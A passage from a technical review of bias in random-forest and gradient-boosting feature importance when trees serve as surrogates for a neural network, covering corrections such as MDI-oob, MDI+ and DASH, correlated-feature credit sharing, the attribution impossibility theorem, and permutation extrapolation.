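| randomForest | Bootstrap | 19.4% | 41.3% | 70.1% | 92.8% |
| randomForest | Subsampling | 18.6% | 40.0% | 71.0% | 91.9% |
| cforest | Bootstrap | 32.4% | 64.8% | 91.0% | 98.9% |
| cforest | Subsampling | 37.0% | 72.9% | 94.3% | 99.4% |

The column headings show the probability of the outcome for each value of the binary feature. For the weakest effect, the standard forest did no better than guessing.

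The bias also made predictions worse. When the effect was strongest, the standard forest misclassified 40.3% of new cases, compared with 33.8% for cforest with subsampling. The lowest possible error rate was 30%. In a surrogate, splits on useless features could lower fidelity in the same way.

### The separate effect of bootstrap sampling

Cforest's split criterion isn't biased towards features with many categories, but with bootstrap samples cforest still split on them more often. To find out why, Strobl and colleagues ran a chi-squared test of association directly between each useless feature and the outcome. The p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the original data, as they should be when there is no association, but shifted towards 0 on bootstrap samples of the same data.

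Any sample contains small accidental associations. A bootstrap sample exaggerates them because it leaves out some rows and repeats others. The exaggeration is larger for features with many categories. With 120 rows and 20 categories, each category has about six rows, so duplicating one can noticeably change the category's average.

Collecting more data doesn't help, because the bootstrap sample grows along with the original one. Drawing rows without replacement (subsampling) does help, but the table shows that it makes little difference on its own in a standard forest, because the biased choice of splits has a much larger effect.

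### How strong a signal has to be, and how deep the trees are

The bias remained when Zhou and Hooker repeated the null case with 1,000 rows instead of 120 and trees of depth 5. They then gave the binary feature an increasingly strong effect. For a binary outcome, the feature ranked first once its correlation with the outcome exceeded about 0.2, which is about 4% of the variance explained. For a numerical outcome, it had to explain about 8%. So in data like these, the bias mostly affects the order of weak features, and a binary feature that ranks first does so despite the bias.

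They also tried the method on US census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They added a column of random numbers to the 5,000 training rows, and that column ranked third in importance. The survey weight, which records how many people each respondent represents and has little to do with income, was also in the top three. Three corrected measures gave the random column a score close to zero.

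Deep trees make the problem much worse. In another simulation, Zhou and Hooker used one informative binary feature and nine useless features with up to ten values. With a numerical outcome, the informative feature had an average rank of 3.7 in trees of depth 3 but came last in trees of depth 10.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, explain this with a bound. If the useless features are independent of the useful ones, their total expected importance is at most a constant times

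d · log(n·p) / m

where d is the maximum depth, n is the number of rows, p is the number of features and m is the smallest permitted leaf size. Doubling the minimum leaf size halves the bound. In a simulation modelled on the 2007 experiment, but with 200 rows, they raised the minimum from 1 to 50 and the scores of the useless features fell sharply.

Li and colleagues expect the bias to be very small when every leaf holds more than about √n rows (100 in a data set of 10,000). An analyst who needs deeper trees for fidelity can grow them and count only the splits near the top. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, similarly recommends counting only the nodes with enough data to estimate impurity reliably.

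### Does a surrogate inherit the bias?

The forests in these experiments learned from outcomes that contained a great deal of chance. A surrogate's target usually contains none, because most networks return the same output every time they receive the same row. Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, prove a result that shows why this matters. For a tree whose splits are fixed in advance, the expected importance of feature k is

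(importance without noise) + σ² · (number of splits on k) / n

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the target and n is the number of rows. Features with more splits receive more of the undeserved credit in the second term. In a surrogate, σ² is zero and the term disappears.

Scornet's analysis shows that when a tree is fully grown, with a single row in every leaf, the importances add up to the variance of the signal plus the variance of the noise. For a surrogate there is no noise term, so they add up to the variance of the network's output. This fixes only the total, so a useless feature can still be assigned importance that belongs to a useful one.

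Random subsets of features are one way this happens. Suppose there are ten features, the network uses two of them, and the forest considers three at each node. At 47% of nodes, neither useful feature is available. The forest must then split on a useless one while most of the network's output is still unexplained, and the unexplained part acts as noise for that split. At the root of a tree with 1,000 rows, splitting on a useless feature with 20 categories would explain about 1.2% of the output's variance by chance. With 100,000 rows, the figure would be about 0.012%.

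This undeserved importance is smaller at deeper nodes, because earlier splits on useful features make the outputs within each node more alike and leave less variance to reduce. When a tree is fit to noisy outcomes instead, the variance within a node tends to stay around σ² however many useful splits come before it.

Very small nodes can also distort importance rankings. If a node has ten rows, each in a different category of some feature, a split on that feature can separate the high outputs from the low ones perfectly, whatever the network computed. A useless feature can therefore beat a useful one, even if both are available and there is no noise.

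Finally, any part of the network's output that the surrogate cannot reproduce acts as noise. This includes the part that depends on inputs the surrogate lacks, unless other features predict it. Missing inputs probably account for some of the 5% to 19% of the variance in DeBERTa's scores that Hemenway and Wolfe's forests left unexplained.

Even 19% is small compared with the noise in the experiments on corrections. In the simulated regressions by Li and colleagues and by Zhou and Hooker, noise made up about 99% of the outcome's variance. Those results show that impurity importance can fail badly, but they are a poor guide to the size of the problem in a typical surrogate.

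| Choice | Bias should be small | Bias should persist |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | Tens of thousands of queries to the network | A few hundred rows from a fixed file |
| Inputs | Surrogate has every input that the network uses | Some of the network's inputs are missing |
| Leaves | At least 100 rows each | One row or a few rows each |
| Features considered at each split | All or most of them | A small random subset |

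The table is based on an argument from the formulas. None of these studies trained a forest on a network's outputs and measured the bias. The closest evidence is Tan and colleagues' surrogate for the weapon formula, which gave no weight to unused features. That result fits the argument, since they had many rows and a target without noise, but they did not use impurity importance.

With only 1,309 passengers, the Titanic surrogate is closer to the case in the right-hand column, so this bias could easily explain part of the high rank of its cabin feature, which has many values.

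### Measuring and removing the bias with shadow features

An analyst can measure the bias in a particular surrogate by adding a shuffled copy of each feature, called a shadow feature, to the surrogate's inputs. A shadow feature has the same values as the original, but in random order. The network never receives the shadow feature, so the network's output cannot depend on it, and any importance the surrogate assigns to it is spurious. If a shuffled copy of cabin scored nearly as high as cabin itself, cabin's rank would be very weak evidence that the network relies on it.

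Mao, Peng and Wang (2022), in *Nonparametric Feature Selection by Random Forests and Deep Neural Networks*, turn this into a correction, building on earlier work by Sandri and Zuccolotto. They shuffle the rows, train a forest on the real and shadow features together, and subtract each shadow's importance from that of its original. They repeat this R times and take the average:

Corrected importance(k) = (1/R) Σ (Fₖ − Fₖ†)

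Fₖ is the importance of feature k in one repetition, and Fₖ† is the importance of its shadow. Sandri and Zuccolotto suggest 100 repetitions, each with twice the usual number of features. The R package ranger has a faster version of this method. Mao and colleagues caution against selecting features by importance alone, because there is little theory behind such scores.

For a surrogate, this correction needs no further queries to the network. But it can't show whether a feature is only a stand-in for a correlated one, because shuffling breaks the shadow's link to every real feature.

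### Using rows that the tree has not seen

Another approach treats the bias as a form of overfitting, because the usual calculation chooses a split and scores it on the same rows. Each tree in a bootstrap forest leaves out about a third of the rows, called out-of-bag rows, and scoring the splits on these could be fairer.

Simply recalculating the drop in impurity on the out-of-bag rows doesn't work because, as Li and colleagues point out, the drop is still never negative, so accidental gains still add up. Their method, MDI-oob, starts from each feature's contribution to a prediction. As a row moves down the tree, the average target changes at every split, and a feature's contribution is the sum of the changes at splits on that feature. They prove that ordinary impurity importance is the average, over the training rows, of this contribution times the target. MDI-oob takes the same average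 over the out-of-bag rows, where a useless feature's contributions have no systematic relation to the target.

Zhou and Hooker's version for classification, UFI, modifies the Gini index by replacing each class's squared share with its share among the training rows multiplied by its share among the out-of-bag rows. They prove that a feature's expected score is zero if it is unrelated to the outcome in every region of the data, and prove the same for a related formula for numerical outcomes.

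Li and colleagues compared these methods on 1,000 simulated rows with 50 features that each had 2 to 51 different values. Five of the ten features with the fewest values affected the outcome. Each score in the next table is an AUC, the probability that a useful feature ranks above a useless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Importance measure | Classification, minimum leaf of 1 row | Classification, minimum leaf of 100 rows | Regression, minimum leaf of 1 row | Regression, minimum leaf of 100 rows |
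|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Impurity recalculated on out-of-bag rows | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| ranger's corrected impurity | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| cforest | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| UFI | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

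An AUC of 0.12 is far worse than guessing, because the uncorrected measure ranked the useless features with many values first. Larger leaves alone raised the AUC to 0.63. In the regressions, even the best corrections did little better than guessing. They stopped features with many values from dominating but couldn't detect a signal that made up only 1% of the variance.

The choice of method mattered much less on easier data. Li and colleagues also simulated outcomes from real measurements of the fruit-fly genome. In the regressions with large leaves, every method scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

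TreeSHAP, which Hemenway and Wolfe used, does not avoid the problem if the trees have split on useless features. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) lists SHAP values among the scores that the bias affects, and notes that the bias extends to tree-based models other than random forests. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes a pessimistic score that penalises features whose importance is unstable. This penalty lowers the scores of useless features with many values, but the paper does not claim that it removes the bias entirely.

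### MDI+

Agarwal and colleagues base their correction, MDI+, on the equivalence between a tree and a linear regression with one input for each split. Under this equivalence, a feature's impurity importance divided by the variance of the target is the R² on the training rows of a model that keeps only the splits on that feature. MDI+ modifies this calculation by adding the original feature to the regression as a linear term, shrinking the coefficients to limit overfitting, and predicting each row with coefficients estimated without that row. The analyst can also replace R² with another measure of fit, such as one less sensitive to outliers.

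Agarwal and colleagues tested MDI+ on features with few values by simulating between 50 and 1,000 rows with the same five types of feature as in the 2007 experiment. Only the binary feature affected the outcome, and in the regression version it explained 10% of the variance. Over 50 repetitions, MDI+ identified the binary feature, and ordinary impurity importance did not. But MDI-oob, permutation importance and TreeSHAP identified it too, so this test gives no reason to prefer MDI+ to the simpler alternatives. The bias returned when they scored MDI+ on the training rows, so MDI+ seems to avoid it mainly by predicting rows that the regression hasn't seen.

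MDI+ further complicates the use of surrogates because its regression is a new model, which Agarwal and colleagues call RF+, and its predictions differ from those of the original forest. An analyst who reports MDI+ scores should therefore measure the fidelity of RF+ to the network. It may well be higher than the original forest's, since RF+ had a higher R² on test data than the random forest in 17 of 18 tasks predicting how cancer cells respond to drugs.

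### What common software reports

Uncorrected impurity importance was still the default for random forests in scikit-learn in 2025, according to Agarwal and colleagues. R's randomForest package reports it too, alongside permutation importance. An analyst who wants a corrected score has to choose one: cforest from the R package party, the corrected impurity option in ranger, or MDI+ from the Python package imodels. If a report gives a surrogate's "feature importance" from scikit-learn without naming the measure, it is probably the uncorrected one. The reader then needs to know how many distinct values each feature has and how small the leaves are before trusting the ranking.

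## How trees divide credit among correlated features

If two features carry nearly the same information, a tree can split on either with little loss of fidelity. A random forest tends to spread the credit over both, while gradient boosting can concentrate it on one. Refitting the surrogate with a different random seed can change the ranking even though the network has stayed the same.

### Two near-duplicates at one split

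In the running example, the network computes x₁ + 0.4·x₃, and the unused feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.95 with x₁. A tree's first split can use any of the three features. For a normally distributed feature, the best split is at the mean, and it captures 2/π (about 64%) of the output variance that the feature accounts for alone.

| Feature | Output variance it accounts for alone | Drop in variance from the first split |
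|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.637 |
| x₂ | 0.95² = 0.903 | 0.575 |
| x₃ | 0.16 | 0.102 |

With plenty of rows, x₁ beats x₂ whenever both are available, but with only 100, x₂ would beat x₁ roughly 9% of the time by chance because variation in x₃ adds noise to the comparison.

A random forest often can't split on x₁ because it considers only some of the features at each node. Suppose it picks two of the three at random. It then makes the first split on x₁ if the pair includes x₁, and on x₂ if the pair is x₂ and x₃. So a third of the trees split first on x₂, and none split first on x₃, which the network does use. If the forest considered all three features at each node, almost every tree would split first on x₁.

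Further down the tree, x₂ becomes a poorer substitute for x₁. After a split on x₁ at 0, each branch covers only half of x₁'s range, but the part of x₂ that is unrelated to x₁ varies as much as before. Within a branch, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ falls from 0.95 to 0.88. x₂ therefore gets most of its credit near the top of the trees, where splits reduce variance the most.

### Shared credit in a forest

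Exact copies of a feature produce identical splits, so a forest splits on each about equally often. The next table gives approximate scores for data with several identical copies of x₁, only one of which the network uses.

| Identical columns of x₁ | Impurity importance of each | Reliance on each | Mean absolute Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
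| 3 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| x₃, for comparison | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With three columns, each already scores below x₃ on the surrogate's reliance and on Shapley values. On impurity importance, this takes seven columns. Reliance falls fastest because it depends on the square of each column's weight. An analyst who reads only the top of such a ranking would miss the network's main input, and the unused copies would score as high as the column the network uses.

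*Machine learning and multi‐omic analysis reveal contrasting recombination landscape* reports the same sharing in real data from the oilseed rape genome, where random forests spread importance more evenly within clusters of correlated features than the other models tested did. The forests' rankings also barely changed when the highly correlated features were absent. This stability makes a ranking easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show that the model a forest imitates uses every feature in a cluster.

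Agarwal and colleagues simulated a harder case, with 250 rows and 100 features. Fifty features were correlated with one another, and the outcome depended on six of them. The other 50 were independent and irrelevant to the outcome. When the signal made up only 10% of the outcome's variance and the correlation was high, impurity importance and TreeSHAP ranked the independent features above the six real ones. The correlated features competed with each other for splits, so the trees split more often on the independent features as the correlation rose, and both measures credited those features for fitting noise in the training rows. Permutation importance, MDI-oob and MDI+ still ranked the six real features first.

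This reversal depends on noise. With a signal of 40%, every method ranked the real features above the independent ones, although impurity importance and TreeSHAP did so only narrowly. Surrogates are usually fitted to far less noisy data, so credit sharing among copies, which happens even without noise, is the more likely problem for them.

### Early splits and all splits

Early studies of random forests gave seemingly conflicting results on whether trees favour correlated features. Strobl, Boulesteix, Kneib and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that correlated features were more likely to be chosen for the first split of each tree, but that most of this advantage disappeared when all splits were counted. Nicodemus and Malley (2009), in *Predictor correlation impacts machine learning algorithms*, found that, across all splits, forests used uncorrelated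 features more often unless the effects were very large.

In 2010, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, resolved most of the conflict, with Strobl among the co-authors. They reused the 2008 design, which has 12 features and a linear outcome:

- Features A, B, C and D have correlations of 0.9 with each other and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0.
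- Features E, F and G are independent and have weights of −5, −5 and −2.
- The other five features are independent and have no effect.

The simulation used 500 datasets of 2,000 rows each and forests of 5,000 trees. D has no effect of its own, but it is correlated with A, B and C, which do. A regression on D alone therefore gives it a weight of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, more than twice the size of E's weight. D's correlation with the outcome is about 0.79, while E's is only −0.36. The first split compares features one at a time, so it strongly favors D over E.

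Once a tree has split on A, however, B, C and D can add much less. E has no substitute, so its contribution is still available. When the forests had more than one candidate feature at each node, they chose E and F slightly more often over all splits than the correlated features.

When no feature affected the outcome, the forests chose uncorrelated features more often than correlated ones, even at the first split. The reason is clearest in the extreme case where A, B, C and D are identical. They would always tie, so the 12 features would amount to nine distinct candidates. Each uncorrelated feature would be chosen for a ninth of the splits, or 11%, and the four copies would share the remaining ninth, at 2.8% each.

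| Situation | First split | All splits |
|---|---|---|
| The correlated features predict the outcome | Favours correlated features | Slightly favours uncorrelated features |
| No feature predicts the outcome | Favours uncorrelated features | Favours uncorrelated features |

The first row is the one that matters for a surrogate, since a network's output always depends on something. That row also means that a score based on counting splits can disagree with impurity importance, because one early split can outweigh many later ones. In the running example, a first split on x₁ removes 55% of the output's variance.

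The number of candidates at each node also affected the scores. With one candidate, correlated features had higher permutation importance than uncorrelated features with weights of the same size. With eight, the scores of C and D fell relative to those of A and B, which better matched their weights. But A and B often still scored above E and F, although a model with these weights relies on all four equally. Strobl and colleagues proposed reducing such differences by shuffling a feature only among rows with similar values of its correlated features.

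### How boosting can concentrate credit

In gradient boosting, each tree fits the residual left by the trees before it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this gives a lasting advantage to whichever correlated feature the first trees happen to split on. Subtracting a fraction of the first tree's predictions removes some of the signal that the correlated features share, so all of them become less useful to the next tree. But according to Caraker and colleagues, the feature already used remains slightly more useful than the others, and this advantage builds up over hundreds of trees.

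The paper illustrates the idea with two steps of linear boosting on an outcome that depends only on feature A. After the first step uses A, the gain from using A again is 1/ρ² times the gain from using feature B, where ρ is the correlation between A and B. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is 1.23. But the ratio was the same before the first step, because A is the real cause, so the example doesn't show that being used first gives a feature an advantage.

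The same algebra gives the opposite result in the running example. Before boosting starts, x₁ offers 1.11 times the gain of x₂. If the first step uses x₂ by mistake, with a learning rate of 0.1, the ratio rises to 1.13, so linear boosting would tend to correct the mistake. Caraker and colleagues themselves note that linear boosting alternates between two features when the outcome depends equally on both. They suggest that credit builds up in real boosted trees because of threshold cuts, interactions between levels of a tree, and random limits on which features each tree can use. The case for first-mover bias therefore rests on their experiments.

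The most direct experiment used a group of five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. In a single boosted model, the top feature's share of the group's importance grew steadily with the number of trees. The share stayed flat when the same total number of trees was split among independently trained models and the results were averaged.

They also measured the stability of the rankings across 50 runs, defined as the average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means identical rankings. Each run used newly simulated data with 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. The outcome was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise.

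| Method | Stability at correlation 0 | Stability at correlation 0.9 | Prediction error at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned model | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.613 |
| One very large model (about 15,000 trees) | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.733 |
| Average of 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.576 |
| DASH, an average of more varied models | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.591 |

The tuned model is about as stable as the averages when features are uncorrelated but clearly less stable at a correlation of 0.9, so correlation does seem to cause the difference. The very large model is weaker evidence of this because it trails the tuned model by 0.020 at 0.9 but also by 0.017 at zero, where no features are near-duplicates. It also predicts worse, so overfitting may explain much of its instability.

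All of these correlations look high because every method separates strong groups from weak ones. The top five features varied more. Their overlap between runs was about 0.55 for the tuned model, 0.43 for the very large one and 0.86 for DASH. Averaging over seeds gave an overlap of 0.92.

DASH improved stability most on a breast cancer data set with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, including radius, perimeter and area. Twenty-one pairs of features had absolute correlations above 0.9. Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the random seeds, so all the variation came from training. Stability was 0.376 for the tuned model and 0.925 for DASH. On California house prices, where the correlations are weaker, stability rose only from 0.969 to 0.978, which could be chance.

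A single random forest scored 0.922 on the breast cancer data, close to DASH, because a forest already averages independently grown trees. This is a reason to use a forest as the surrogate. In the simulations, however, forests had a stability of 0.978 at a correlation of 0.9 but an overlap of only 0.375 in their top five features, so an analyst should still refit a forest to see whether its leading features change.

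All of these models learned from real or simulated outcomes rather than a network's outputs. Because a network's outputs are noise-free, training a surrogate on them should make it easier to tell a feature the network uses from one that is only correlated with it, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Averaging over refitted surrogates

DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP, is Caraker and colleagues' remedy. An analyst can apply it to surrogates by using the network's outputs as the target:

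1. Train 200 boosted models with randomly chosen settings, and let each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features.
2. Keep the models whose errors on validation rows are close to the best.
3. Select up to 30 of these that differ most in the features they use.
4. Compute TreeSHAP values for each selected model on the same held-out rows, and average them for each row and feature.
5. Measure how much the values vary between models.

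The analyst then ranks features by the mean absolute value of the averages. Simply retraining with different seeds worked as well as DASH when the outcome was linear. When the outcome involved curves and interactions and the features had a correlation of 0.9, DASH's stability was 0.887, compared with 0.857 for retraining with different seeds and 0.811 for one tuned model.

Because Shapley values add across models, averaging them over models that use the same background rows gives exactly the Shapley values of a surrogate that averages the models' predictions. The ranking describes this averaged surrogate, so the analyst should measure its fidelity.

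For step 5, Caraker and colleagues divide the spread of a feature's values across models by the feature's importance. They present a high result as a sign of instability, typically due to correlation. But in their simulations, the index fell almost steadily as true importance rose (rank correlation of about −0.99), so a high result may only mean that the feature is weak.

Comparing pairs directly is more informative. The analyst refits the surrogate M times, calculates the gap between two features' importances in each refit, and divides the average gap by its standard error. If the result is between −1.96 and 1.96, the refits don't establish an order. To put two features in their long-run order with 95% probability, the analyst needs about

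M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

refits, where Δ is the average gap and σ is its standard deviation across refits. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, estimate that the least stable pair in the breast cancer data, perimeter and area, needs about 120.

Resampling the explained rows does not replace refitting the model. In another simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the order of correlated features flipped between runs 18.7% of the time with a single model. The rate was 18.8% after bootstrapping that model's SHAP values and 3.7% after averaging over 25 models. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions Through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score for how consistently surrogates use features when refitted to bootstrap samples.

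Stability doesn't make a ranking correct. Caraker and colleagues tested a pair in which only one feature affected the outcome, much like x₁ and x₂. At a correlation of 0.9, every method ranked the two features in the same order in all 50 runs, with the real cause well ahead on average. The unused feature still received 6.8% of the credit from one tuned model, 7.4% from averaging over seeds and 8.9% from DASH. Averaging had no instability to remove, and it slightly increased the unused feature's credit. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH's figure rose to 17.3%.

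### The attribution impossibility theorem

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can have three desirable properties at once when equally acceptable models disagree about the order of two features. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The properties are:

- **Faithful.** If a model gives feature j more importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
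- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model under consideration.
- **Complete.** The ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The proof assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model gives j more importance and another gives k more. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must put one of the two features above the other. If it puts j above k, stability requires the same order for the model that gives k more importance. But faithfulness to that model requires k above j, which is a contradiction. Putting k above j leads to the same contradiction with the other model.

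A ranking from one model is faithful and complete, but it can change after retraining. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable but incomplete, because interchangeable features get equal scores.

The theorem says nothing about how unequal the scores of correlated features will be. For boosting, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio by adding two assumptions. They assume that a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits. They also assume that, with T trees, the feature chosen first gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and every other feature in its group gets (1 − ρ²) times as many. The first feature's importance is then

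1 / (1 − ρ²)

times that of the others, or 5.26 times at a correlation of 0.9. Lean confirms that the ratio follows from the assumptions, but it can't confirm that real boosted trees satisfy them. Caraker and colleagues also counted splits in boosted models with 100 trees, fitted to 2,000 rows:

| Tree depth | Ratio at correlation 0.3 | Ratio at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
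| 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |
| Predicted by the formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |

The formula greatly overstates the imbalance at high correlations. One reason is that a single cut captures only part of a feature's signal. Replacing ρ² with 0.6ρ² gives an imbalance of 1.95 for trees of depth 1 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measured value. The formula also fails for deep trees, which have a large imbalance even when the correlation is low. The derivation assumes a small learning rate and the experiment used a rate of 1, so the experiment is not a clean test of the formula. Still, the measurements don't support expecting a fivefold difference in practice.

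For random forests, they argue informally that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, because the trees are independent, so early choices can't build up. This argument applies to interchangeable features, but in the running example, a forest that considers two features at each node gives x₁ twice as many first splits as x₂, however many trees it has.

### A fixed network and a changing surrogate

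The theorem doesn't rule out a correct ranking for one fixed network. In the running example, the order x₁, x₃, x₂ is both faithful and complete, and stability across models isn't an issue because there is only one network.

The surrogate can change from seed to seed. The theorem applies to the set of surrogates an analyst would accept if some of them rank x₁ first and others rank x₂ first. Whether the set includes both rankings depends partly on the fidelity the analyst requires. In the running example, a minimum R² above 0.978 would exclude every linear surrogate that reverses the two features, so the theorem would no longer apply to that pair.

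An analyst who can query the network can also settle which of x₁ and x₂ ranks higher by testing it on rows in which they differ. Disagreement between models of real outcomes is harder to remove, because a researcher studying tumours can't obtain one with a large radius and a small perimeter.

Caraker and colleagues also argue that ordinary training inevitably produces opposite rankings, but their argument requires the two features to be interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the joint distribution of the features and the target unchanged. If the network uses only x₁, the features are not interchangeable unless x₂ is an exact copy of x₁.

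When a set of refitted surrogates does produce a tie, its meaning depends on the network:

| Network | Network's reliance on x₁ and x₂ | Average of many surrogates | Is the tie correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, with interchangeable features | 0.5 and 0.5 | Tie | Yes |
| x₁, with x₂ an exact copy | 2 and 0 | Tie | No |

In the second case, more refits only make the wrong answer more precise. The analyst can report that the surrogates don't distinguish x₁ from x₂, but not that the network relies on them equally. The same limit applies to any conclusion about fairness that depends on which of two correlated features the network uses.

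Retraining the network may also shift its own reliance between correlated features. Caraker and colleagues point to evidence that networks with indistinguishable test errors can have different Shapley rankings. Anyone who reports a ranking should therefore say which trained version of the network it describes.

### Two versions of TreeSHAP

Two analysts can also get different rankings from the same surrogate if they use different versions of TreeSHAP, because the versions handle features treated as unknown differently. Interventional TreeSHAP fills in the unknown features with values from a set of background rows. Path-dependent TreeSHAP follows both branches whenever a tree splits on an unknown feature, and weights each branch by its share of the training rows.

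The path-dependent version partly reflects correlations, because the rows in a branch depend on the splits above it. It roughly approximates conditional Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that conditional and interventional calculations agree only when the features are independent.

For example, suppose two binary features, a and b, each equal 1 in half of the rows and agree in 90% of rows. A surrogate tree splits on b first, then on a in both branches, and always outputs the value of a, so the split on b has no effect on the output.

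For a row where both features are 1, the path-dependent prediction is 0.5 when neither feature is known. It is 0.9 when only b is known, because 90% of the training rows in the b = 1 branch have a = 1. It is 1 whenever a is known. Adding b raises the prediction by 0.4 if b is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so b's Shapley value is the average, 0.2. Adding a raises the prediction by 0.5 if a is added first and by 0.1 if it is added second, so a's Shapley value is 0.3.

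The next table gives the mean absolute values over all rows. It also includes a simpler tree that splits only on a and makes identical predictions.

| TreeSHAP version | Tree that splits on b, then a | Tree that splits only on a |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | a: 0.50, b: 0 | a: 0.50, b: 0 |
| Path-dependent | a: 0.34, b: 0.20 | a: 0.50, b: 0 |

The path-dependent values differ between two trees that compute the same function. Refitting a surrogate can change the order of its splits, so the ranking from these values can change even when the surrogate's predictions don't. The interventional values match reliance better because they are zero for any feature that doesn't affect the surrogate's output. Aas, Jullum and Løland's objection about unrealistic rows still applies to them, though.

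Both versions describe the surrogate, so neither can show whether the network uses x₂ or the surrogate has substituted it for x₁.

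## Permutation importance and predictions outside the data

Permutation importance uses only a model's predictions, so it doesn't depend on how the trees chose their splits. But shuffling a feature breaks its correlations with other features, so the surrogate has to predict for rows unlike any in its training data. A surrogate forest that closely matches the network on real rows can differ from it on shuffled ones, which can change the ranking.

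### Calculating the score

Leo Breiman introduced the measure in 2001 for random forests. For a surrogate g, the importance of feature j is

Importance(j) = (1/N) Σ [ L(tᵢ, g(xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)) − L(tᵢ, g(xᵢ)) ]

Here xᵢ is row i, xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the same row after the shuffle, tᵢ is the target value for that row, N is the number of rows, and L is the loss, usually the squared error. An analyst calculates it as follows:

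1. Measure the surrogate's average loss on held-out rows.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j across those rows and leave every other column alone.
3. Run the surrogate on the shuffled rows and measure the average loss against the same targets.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second, and average the result over several shuffles.

Permutation importance can measure the surrogate's error against either the real outcome or the network's output. Suppose the real outcome is x₁, the network computes x₁ + 0.4·x₃ as in the running example, and the surrogate copies the network perfectly. The mean squared error against the real outcomes is 0.16 both before and after the analyst shuffles x₃, so x₃ scores zero. The error against the network's outputs rises from 0 to 0.32, which is the network's true reliance on x₃. Measuring error against real outcomes can therefore miss a feature that the network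 uses without becoming more accurate, and an auditor may be looking for such a feature.

When the network's outputs are the target, the rise in error is close to the mean squared change in the surrogate's output. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) that the two are equal for squared error if the model predicts its target perfectly. Otherwise they differ a little. For the surrogate 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.4·x₃, the mean squared change is 0.5 for both x₁ and x₂, but the rise in error is 0.525 for x₁ and 0.475 for x₂.

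The target in step 3 has to remain the network's output for the original row. If the analyst reruns the network on the shuffled row and compares the surrogate's prediction with that output, the result measures the surrogate's fidelity on shuffled rows, not importance.

### Why shuffled rows cause trouble for trees

Shuffling a feature can create impossible rows. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. When the pregnancy column is shuffled, the model has to predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The problem is unavoidable when one feature is calculated from others. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) defines image density as the logarithm of an image's size divided by its width times its length. Shuffling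 size alone produces images whose density contradicts their other measurements.

A tree still gives an output for such rows. Its leaves divide up the whole input space, including the parts without data, and each leaf's output is the average of the training rows in it. If a leaf extends from a region full of data into an empty corner, its points in that corner get the same average, however far they are from the data.

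Hooker and Mentch first demonstrated the effect with two features in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), an earlier version of the same paper. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ had no effect. Both features ranged from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so the data lay along the diagonal of a square and left two corners empty. They trained a forest on 200 rows and repeated this 100 times. Where there was data, the forest's output depended almost entirely on x₁, as it should, but in the empty corners it depended on both features. The shuffled points filled the whole square, so much of the importance score came from those corners.

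For instance, suppose both features are 0.9 in some row and the shuffle changes x₂ to 0.1. The correct output is still 0.9 because x₂ is irrelevant. Some trees sort the shuffled row by splitting on x₁, so it lands in a leaf with rows where both features are high, and they output about 0.9. Others split on x₂, so it lands in a leaf with rows where both features are low, and they output about 0.1. If a quarter of the trees are in the second group, the forest outputs 0.7. The shuffle has changed the output by 0.2, which adds to x₂'s importance score.

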